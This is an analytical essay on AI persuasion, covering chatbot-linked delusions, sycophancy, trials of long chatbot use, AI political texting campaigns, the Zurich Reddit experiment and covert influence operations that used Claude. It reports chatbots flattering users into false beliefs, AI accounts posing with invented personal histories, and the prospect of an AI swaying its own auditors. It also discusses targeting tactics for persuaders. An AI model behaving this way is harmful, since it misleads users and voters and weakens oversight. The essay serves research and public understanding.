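In 2025 newspapers began to report on people who had developed extraordinary beliefs after weeks of talking to a chatbot. Some thought the chatbot was conscious or divine, and others thought it loved them. The press called this "AI psychosis", although doctors don't recognise it as a diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that most cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that often accompany psychosis. The cases typically begin with ordinary use, and the beliefs grow more unusual as the chatbot affirms them.

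The most commonly suspected cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) traces it to the way companies train chatbots. People rate the answers, training makes highly rated answers more common, and people tend to like answers that support what they already think. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because it flattered users too much.

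A simple example shows how a chatbot's agreement can build up. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her neighbour is spying on her. She mentions this to a chatbot, and each reply offers a true fact that would be twice as likely if the neighbour were spying as if not. If she takes these facts for a fair sample, her belief reaches 89% after five replies and 99.6% after ten. If she had instead told the chatbot that the neighbour was probably harmless, ten equally strong facts against spying would have lowered her belief to 0.02%.

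Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of this general kind. The simulated users applied Bayes' rule perfectly and still sometimes became very confident of false beliefs. Neither preventing the chatbot from inventing facts nor telling users that it might be sycophantic ended the problem. The second result is consistent with the ceiling on persuading careful reasoners, which is above zero. A listener who gives a false claim a 20% chance of being true, and correctly judges how often chatbots flatter, can still become 90% confident in it up to 2.8% of the time, or up to 28,000 in every million such listeners.

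Real users may be more or less vulnerable than simulated ones, but experiments on people have had similar results. In 2025 Steve Rathje and colleagues had more than 3,000 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought they were unbiased.

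*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models how delusional content passes between users and chatbots. It finds that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages did more to sustain the content than the chatbot's influence on the user or the user's influence on the chatbot. For example, a chatbot that has called a user a prophet tends to keep writing as if that were true. If this is right, the chatbot's agreement with the user may not be the strongest influence in conversations that go wrong, and starting a new conversation might help more than arguing in the old one, provided the chatbot doesn't remember the old one.

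Newer models seem to behave better. In the chatbot audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants noted that GPT-4o sometimes claimed to be conscious and escalated the user's ideas. GPT-5 challenged such ideas more often, but it sometimes began a correction with a sentence that seemed to endorse the belief.

### How many users are affected?

The clinical evidence consists mostly of individual cases. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) discusses 17 possible cases reported in the media, none of them clinically confirmed. Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a case in more detail in 2025. A 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she wasn't crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants. Either can contribute to psychosis, so her doctors could not tell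 how much the chatbot had mattered.

Søren Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 (about 0.07%) whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health, with delusions among the most common problems. The search would have missed patients who never mentioned a chatbot to their doctors, and it couldn't show whether the 38 patients would have become ill anyway.

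According to *An Echo Chamber of One*, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and reported in 2026 that about one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

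None of these figures measures how many people became deluded because of a chatbot. About 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia, so we would expect hundreds of thousands of weekly users to show signs of psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. Some users would also develop psychosis for the first time by coincidence. A 2019 review by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people per year, which comes to more than 200,000 a year among 800 million users. OpenAI's detection method would also produce 400,000 false alarms if it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000.

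A chatbot causes a belief if the person would not otherwise have come to hold it. It reinforces a belief if the person already holds it or leans towards it, and conversation makes it stronger. Reinforcement can still do serious harm. *The Dynamics of Delusion* points out that mild delusional ideas are fairly common, and that those which need treatment differ in how firmly people hold them, how much they think about them and how much distress they cause. Discussing a harmless delusional idea with a chatbot for six hours a day could therefore turn it into an illness.

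But reinforcement is weak evidence of super-persuasion, because the user chooses which belief gets reinforced. The woman in the example could have become sure of her neighbour's guilt or of his innocence, depending on what she said first. OpenAI also didn't intend for users to believe they were prophets. A persuader promoting a particular product or party has to move people towards something they didn't choose, and the reported delusions are little evidence that chatbots can do this. They do suggest that agreement builds trust, which a persuader could later use to steer someone.

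### Trials of long use

Randomised trials can show whether one thing causes another, at least when the effect is common. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke and whether the conversations were personal, and found only modest effects. People who chose to use it longest ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

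Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues came closer to measuring dependence in trials with 3,532 people, also released in 2025. They varied how relationship-seeking the models were. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet became more attached to them and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health. This is good evidence that a chatbot's design can cause attachment, which helps a persuader who needs people to keep coming back.

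Trials of this size are too small to rule out rare delusions. Even if none of the 981 participants had become deluded, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 2.4 million of ChatGPT's weekly users. To detect rare harms, researchers will need to use much larger samples or measure something more common that precedes the harm, such as growing certainty in an unusual idea.

### One in a thousand

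Cults, scams and chatbot-linked delusions all affect a small share of a large number of people. That can be enough for a persuader who doesn't care who gives in, but it is less useful to one who needs to persuade a particular person.

| Share of people on whom a method works | Chance that it fails on one chosen person | People to approach for an even chance of one success | Successes among a million people |
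|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 7 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 69 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 693 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | About 69,000 | 10 |

A fraudster whose method works on one person in a thousand can expect about a thousand victims among a million people. But if the fraudster needs a bank transfer approved and any of 20 clerks could approve it, trying the method on all 20 gives only about a 2% chance of success.

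Sorting people in advance can raise the success rate without making the persuasion any better. Suppose a quick first message picks out 1% of the million, and this group contains half of the thousand susceptible people. The persuader now talks to 10,000 people and 500 give in, a success rate of 5% instead of 0.1%. Herley's fraudsters sort people with an absurd story, and the Unification Church did it with an invitation to a workshop.

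The table also doesn't show what happens when the persuader tries again. If everyone has a one in a thousand chance of giving in at each attempt, a thousand attempts on one person will succeed 63% of the time. If instead only one person in a thousand can be persuaded at all, repeated attempts on anyone else will fail. People raised in the Unification Church heard its message thousands of times and mostly left, so it can't be quite right that everyone has the same chance at each attempt. But susceptibility isn't fixed either, because people become more open to influence after a bereavement or a move to a new city. Someone who already talks to a chatbot every day may be using it when that happens.

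### Could one AI combine many persuaders?

The best argument for super-persuasion through talk is that perhaps nearly everyone is susceptible to some gifted salesman, preacher or cult leader, and an AI could imitate whichever one suited each listener. As in the earlier example of ten persuaders, the gain depends on whether the persuaders it imitates win over different people.

Suppose 100 movements each keep 4% of the people who come to a workshop, as the Unification Church did. If the chance of joining each one is independent of the others, someone who attends all 100 workshops has a 98% chance of joining at least one movement. Suppose instead that 80% of people would never join any movement and the other 20% have a one in five chance of joining each. Every movement still keeps 4%, but all of them together can never win over more than 20%.

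The evidence on overlap is mixed. Galanter found that people with weaker outside ties were more likely to join, and such people are presumably more open to other close-knit groups too. But surveys by AARP, an American organisation for older people, have found that victims of investment fraud tend to be men with more education and income than average, while victims of lottery fraud tend to have less of both. Someone who dismisses a lottery letter may still be open to an investment pitch. The overlap is probably large among groups that offer belonging and smaller between very different kinds of appeal.

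Sceptics reply that an AI can copy what these persuaders say but not the circumstances that helped them. The Church offered a house full of friends, and the prisons kept people locked in. Most of the influence faded when people left those surroundings. A chatbot can't stop anyone from talking to friends and family. It may not have to if the person is already alone and spends every evening with it, but then it depends on finding such people. This is a convincing objection to the idea that an AI could win over nearly anyone, but it is much less reassuring about people who are already isolated.

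Existing data could help to measure how often different persuaders win over the same people. Many people took part in the 2025 British experiments more than once, and often met a different model with different instructions. A single person's change of rating is mostly noise, but with thousands of repeat participants, researchers could check whether those who moved furthest the first time also moved furthest the second. If they did, even after allowing for how ratings drift in the control group, adding more kinds of persuader would mostly win over the same people again. If the two changes were unrelated, switching between persuaders would help an AI far more.

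## From one conversation to an influence campaign

A political campaign doesn't need to win over any particular voter, because one vote counts as much as another. But it has to get people to talk to its AI, and in most experiments researchers paid them to. Outside an experiment, the number of people who take part can matter far more than how persuasive the AI is.

### A product of small numbers

The effect of a campaign is roughly:

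votes gained = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share retained − votes that opponents win back

Suppose a campaign invites all 5 million voters in a state to talk to its AI, and 1% do. If the 50,000 conversations raise support for the candidate by 10 percentage points among these voters, the campaign gains 5,000 supporters. If 40% of the effect lasts until polling day, about the share that remained in the one-month follow-ups, the campaign keeps 2,000 of them, or 0.04% of the electorate, before the other side responds.

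If those 2,000 people would otherwise have voted for the rival, the gap between the candidates changes by 4,000 votes. That would have been enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won by 537 votes, but not in Georgia in 2020, where Joe Biden won by nearly 12,000 out of about 5 million.

| Change to the example | Votes gained | Share of the electorate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 0.04% |
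| Effect of 2 points instead of 10 | 400 | 0.008% |
| 14% retained instead of 40% | 700 | 0.014% |
| All conversations just before the vote, with nothing lost | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% of voters converse instead of 1% | 20,000 | 0.4% |
| The AI permanently converts everyone it talks to | At most 50,000 | 1% |
| Half of all voters converse | 100,000 | 2% |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, but some factors have much more room to grow than others. In this example, an AI with unlimited persuasive power would still gain less than an ordinary one that half the electorate talked to.

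The formula leaves out word of mouth. If each new supporter wins over 0.2 other people on average, and those people do the same, the total rises by 25%. It would rise much further if each supporter won over nearly one other person, but few political messages spread like that.

### How far campaigns move votes

In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American elections, including nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. They found exceptions when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked hard to identify persuadable voters. Contacting people long before the election also had some effect when it was measured immediately, but the effect faded before the vote.

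By the time of a general election, most voters know which party they prefer, and they hear from both sides. An average effect near zero doesn't rule out an effect large enough to decide a very close race, but it makes it unlikely that any campaign in these experiments had a method that worked on most people.

Advertisements also have small effects in experiments where people are sure to see them. In a 2020 study, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The advertisements moved ratings of the candidates by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect varied little with who paid for the advertisement, whether it attacked or praised a candidate, or who watched it. The gain from choosing among drafts depends on how much their effects differ, so these results suggest that searching for a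 much better advertisement would help little.

AI conversations have done better. The main study of their effect on candidate preference (Hause Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) includes the election experiment with Trump and Harris voters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This matches the published study, although Science News described the larger shift as towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

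The 10 points in the worked example are therefore close to the best result for AI so far, and probably too high for an American presidential race. A shift of 3.9 points on a preference scale also doesn't necessarily mean that 3.9% of people change their vote.

These results are compatible with Kalla and Broockman's. Lin and colleagues questioned people immediately after a six-minute conversation with a chatbot, whereas the field experiments measured the effect that remained when campaigns contacted people who were busy, uninterested or already hearing from a rival. An AI campaign would face the same obstacles.

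### The price of attention

Online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they affect each person who does. Ben Tappin, one of the researchers in the British persuasion experiments, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that research has concentrated on persuasiveness when it should have concentrated on exposure. A post that is twice as persuasive as another but reaches a thousandth as many people has one five-hundredth of the total impact.

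Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first ran two survey experiments with 10,417 participants in total. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state fees at state colleges, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks. In the other, which covered three issues, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

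The chatbots in these experiments typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. The AI that beat the debaters wrote about 1,900, so a current model with better instructions might well have outperformed the videos.

The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. In a second round, they offered people $1 to take part. Of the 8,253 users who saw that advertisement, 102 (about 1%) wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two.

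| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| AI, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| AI, paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

Running the AI cost about 5 cents per conversation. For unpaid users, the other $3.63 went toward finding someone willing to talk, so cheaper AI would hardly lower the total cost. Other advertisers have also found it expensive to get people to act. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) describes two advertising campaigns for a social media account with reliable health information. The campaigns cost $491.53 and gained the account three followers.

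AI looks cheaper than video in the table only because Chen and colleagues assumed that a video advertisement would keep just 1% of its survey effect when people saw it in ordinary life. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would put the cost of video at about $7 per person persuaded. The researchers assumed that AI would keep its whole effect. If it kept only half, its cost would rise to between $96 and $148.

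This was a deliberately cautious way to assess a danger, and Chen and colleagues say it may overstate the AI's effect. It is a poor guide for a campaign deciding how to spend its money. The "votes" in their estimates are also changes of opinion on a policy, which are easier to produce than changes in whom people vote for. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives nearly the same range, $48 to $75, for the version of the study since published in a journal.

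The two methods also differ in how many minds they could change. Recruiting every active American user of the survey site would change about 5,500 minds. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would change an estimated 57,000, or 0.04% of them, the same share as in the worked example. Even that estimate assumes that the last million people are as easy to interest as the first 8,000.

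### Chatbots that text voters

American campaigns have begun to try this on real voters. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts texted people it had identified as undecided and invited them to ask questions of a virtual assistant that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that, by the group's own count, it texted more than 1.1 million people and more than 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. The conversations took place over less than three weeks, according to Deseret News (2026).

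If those 10,000 conversations had the same effect and retention as the worked example, they gained Taylor about 400 votes. She won easily, but nobody has published a measurement of whether the assistant changed any votes. Some of the people who replied may have already supported her or written only to complain.

Human volunteers had turned a higher share of attempts into conversations in the same state a year earlier. The Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025) claims 25,605 conversations from 661,330 attempts by phone and at the door, or 3.9%. Those attempts took far more human labour than sending a million texts, so the AI may still have been cheaper per conversation.

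The companies that sell these systems report much higher engagement. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, quotes Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, who says that 5 to 10% of people respond, that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, and that some talk to the AI for hours. He also says that his firm sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both sets of figures could be true if the firm texts each person several times or if many responses don't become conversations. They are a vendor's claims, and nobody has checked them independently.

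If these claims are right, between 0.5% and 2% of the people a campaign texts have a long exchange. That is enough to help in a close race, and the campaign also learns what voters care about. A human almost always writes the first message, and the AI takes over when someone replies.

If AI messages work, campaigns could send so many that the channel becomes less effective. Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control* (2024) cites an estimate that Americans received 15 billion political texts in 2022, about 50 for every phone. Jessica Alter, who helps Democratic campaigns with technology, told Javaid that texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that rescuing channels people already hate is not the best use of AI. Even a campaign with a persuasive AI has to compete with less persuasive ones for the few minutes people spend reading messages.

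Small effects on many people can be worth more than large effects on a few. *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* reports Vote Forward's own test of letters from volunteers, in which one kind raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points. At that rate, letters to a million similar people would bring out 6,000 extra voters, while the campaign in the worked example gains 400 votes per million people contacted. The comparison overstates the letters' advantage, because not all the extra voters would support the same candidate and the other kind of letter had almost no effect.

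### Telling people that it is AI

California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, according to Javaid. Such labels seem to do little to protect people who go on to read the arguments. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2026) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no detectable effect on how much people changed their minds. Chen and colleagues told some participants that their chatbot was human and others that it was an AI, and the estimated difference in persuasion between the two groups was 0.00 scale points.

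DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased, even though people may reasonably think that an argument is as good as its evidence, whoever wrote it. A label that names the campaign behind the AI might therefore protect them better than one that discloses only the use of AI.

Labels could also stop people from replying at all. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them about an issue, in some versions to change their minds. It reports that people reacted less favourably when the contact was meant to persuade them and when it came from AI. Reactions to an imagined message are weak evidence of how people would react to a real one. But if people do avoid labelled chatbots, labelling would reduce the share who engage, which is already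 the smallest number in the formula.

### An experiment without consent

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI-powered accounts to reply to posts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI also used in its tests. People who post there award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view, so the poster, rather than an outside rater, decides whether the argument worked.

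*Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's summary, describes a system that chose posts the models could answer without knowledge of recent events. It wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another AI picked the best through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner, and the account posted it after a delay of about 15 minutes to look more human. The team replied to 1,061 posts and kept for analysis the 478 that nobody later deleted.

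| Reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with the poster's inferred age, sex, politics and so on | 18% |
| AI with only the text of the post | 17% |
| AI trained on successful past replies | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The pattern matches the survey experiments well. Personal information made almost no difference, and a model trained to imitate successful replies did worse than ordinary models.

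Many human replies on the forum are careless, so the team's comparison with individual users is more informative than the sixfold lead. The AI without personal information did better than 96% of the forum's experts, meaning users with at least 30 deltas. But the team assigned posts at random only among the kinds of AI, while humans chose which posts to answer. More than half of the posts were also deleted and so dropped out of the study, and people who delete a post may differ from those who leave it up and thank someone for changing their mind.

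The forum is an unusually favourable place to persuade people, since its users ask strangers to argue with them. The reach was also tiny. If the three kinds of AI had about equal numbers of posts, they changed the views of roughly 70 people in four months, though others may have read the replies. The experiment is better evidence about whether people notice that comments are AI-written, as the team reports that no user suggested an AI had written them.

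The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the forum's moderators and users had not agreed to it. They were furious when the team told them in April 2025, especially because some of the AI accounts had used made-up personal histories, including one of a rape survivor. The researchers decided not to publish the study formally.

### Fake newsrooms and real audiences

Covert influence operations also have difficulty finding an audience. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several that used its model Claude, and rates some of them on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale. The scale runs from 1 to 6, based on how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts and what effects it has.

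A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake local news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts to comment on the stories. Claude rewrote real news with whatever slant suited the audience and signed the articles with the names of invented journalists. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest from real people, and the operation rated a 2.

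An operation aimed at Malaysia also rated a 2. It ran about a thousand fake accounts and used census and electoral data to target each of the country's 222 constituencies. Its dashboard showed millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them. The system was built partly to generate fake views, and an operator could set how many each target got. Bots viewing one another's posts don't add anyone to the first term of the formula, though they might mislead the client.

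Editors working for Russian state media used Claude to write articles and captions, then published them through outlets that already had an audience, such as Sputnik and RIA Novosti. Anthropic traced one text to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and another to a live broadcast. Iranian propaganda offices similarly had friendly channels to spread their material, and their operation rated a 3. In all these cases, AI made content easier to produce, but the reach came from existing channels.

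OpenAI drew much the same conclusion from its first report of this kind, in May 2024, which rated all five operations it covered at 2 or lower. But these reports cover only the operations that the companies catch, so they would miss one that reached many people without looking like an influence operation. Anthropic also says that it shut down the French operation before it could build an audience.

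Brendan Nyhan and colleagues take the sceptical view in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026). They expect most people to keep consuming little political news however much AI writes, and they expect lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion to remain hard to achieve. They think AI will probably reinforce what people already see and do. The evidence on campaigns and covert operations fits this view well, but the view would be less convincing if people chose to ask an AI about politics, because nobody would then have to attract their attention.

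### When both sides have an AI

Experiments most often leave out the last term of the formula. Suppose two opposing campaigns in the state of 5 million use equally good AI. One holds 50,000 conversations and gains 2,000 votes, while the other holds 40,000 and gains 1,600. The first campaign's net gain is 400 votes, although both campaigns have paid for all their conversations.

A more persuasive AI still helps. If two campaigns each hold 50,000 conversations, and one moves 14 in 100 people while the other moves 10, the first gains 800 more votes. The ratio between the AI and the coached debaters was also roughly 14 to 10, so even a clear advantage over skilled humans could come to 0.016% of the electorate if both sides held the same number of conversations. In practice, the AI's owner could also hold many more conversations for the same money, which would probably matter more.

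Competition between AI systems might also help people judge what they hear. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about a story they couldn't read, while two AI systems that could read it argued for opposite answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without this help, and making the debaters more persuasive led to more accurate verdicts. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 after hearing from either one AI adviser or two opposing ones. People were about 10% more accurate with two.

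These experiments used questions with a right answer and presented both sides together. In an election, there is no right answer, and voters don't hear both sides together. A voter may talk to one campaign's AI on Monday and the other's on Friday, in which case the more recent message has the advantage, or may only ever talk to one. Nobody seems to have tested two AI persuaders competing for the same voters over several weeks. Such a test could randomly assign people to talk to one side's AI, the other side's, both or neither, and vary the order for those who talk to both.

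### Where a slight advantage is enough

The formula makes AI look weak partly because it describes a mass campaign, but some decisions are made by very few people. Suppose that a committee of nine is about to reject a proposal by five votes to four, and a lobbyist has a 10% chance of changing each opponent's mind. If the chances are independent, he has a 41% chance of winning over at least one of the five, which would be enough to pass the proposal. If AI raises his chance with each opponent to 14%, the proposal has a 53% chance of passing, even though each opponent is still unlikely to change their mind.

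Committee members rarely talk to unfamiliar AIs, and they have staff, colleagues and rival lobbyists who will counter whatever the AI tells them. An AI that already writes their briefings would have easier access. Some people who worry about super-persuasion think the most likely targets are the heads and staff of AI companies, who use the systems all day and tend to be optimistic about them. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the danger that an AI with its own aims could sway the people whose job is to audit it. The sceptics' best reply is that powerful people have rivals, and that a leader who suddenly adopts a strange new policy will meet resistance. Such resistance protects better against bizarre decisions than against ones the leader was already half inclined to make.

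A company that controls a popular assistant is in a stronger position than any campaign, because its audience comes to it. *Artificial Influence* (2023), by Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside, argues that a persuader who can reach millions of people directly could change mass opinion quickly, without waiting for some people to persuade others. In 2024, 13% of British voters consulted a chatbot about the election. If the same share of the 5 million voters consult the assistant, it reaches 650,000 people. A lasting shift of 1 point among them would gain 6,500 votes, more than three times as many as the campaign gained with an effect of 10 points. The assistant can also renew the effect each time they return.

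Language models may shift voters' preferences without anyone planning it. In a 2024 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues, 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with language models that nobody had told to persuade them. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. One short study can't establish how large such effects are in ordinary use. They could favour either party, depending on how a company trains its model.

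Equal access to AI doesn't remove this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if rival campaigns all rent the best systems from the same few companies, those companies can favor one side by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A campaign that can't get its model to make the strongest case for its position may be no better off than one with a weaker model.

A small, steady influence would also be hard to detect in voters. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or video can last up to a week, but concluded that measuring how the effects of several messages add up would take an unrealistic number of participants. By the earlier formula for comparing messages, detecting a 1-percentage-point difference in how people vote takes about 39,000 people in each group.

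Examining the assistant is much easier. Researchers can ask it the same political questions every week and compare how it treats each side, without involving voters. This would catch a company that slants every answer. But if the company slants answers only for users who seem undecided and live in a close constituency, the researchers would need test accounts that look like those users.
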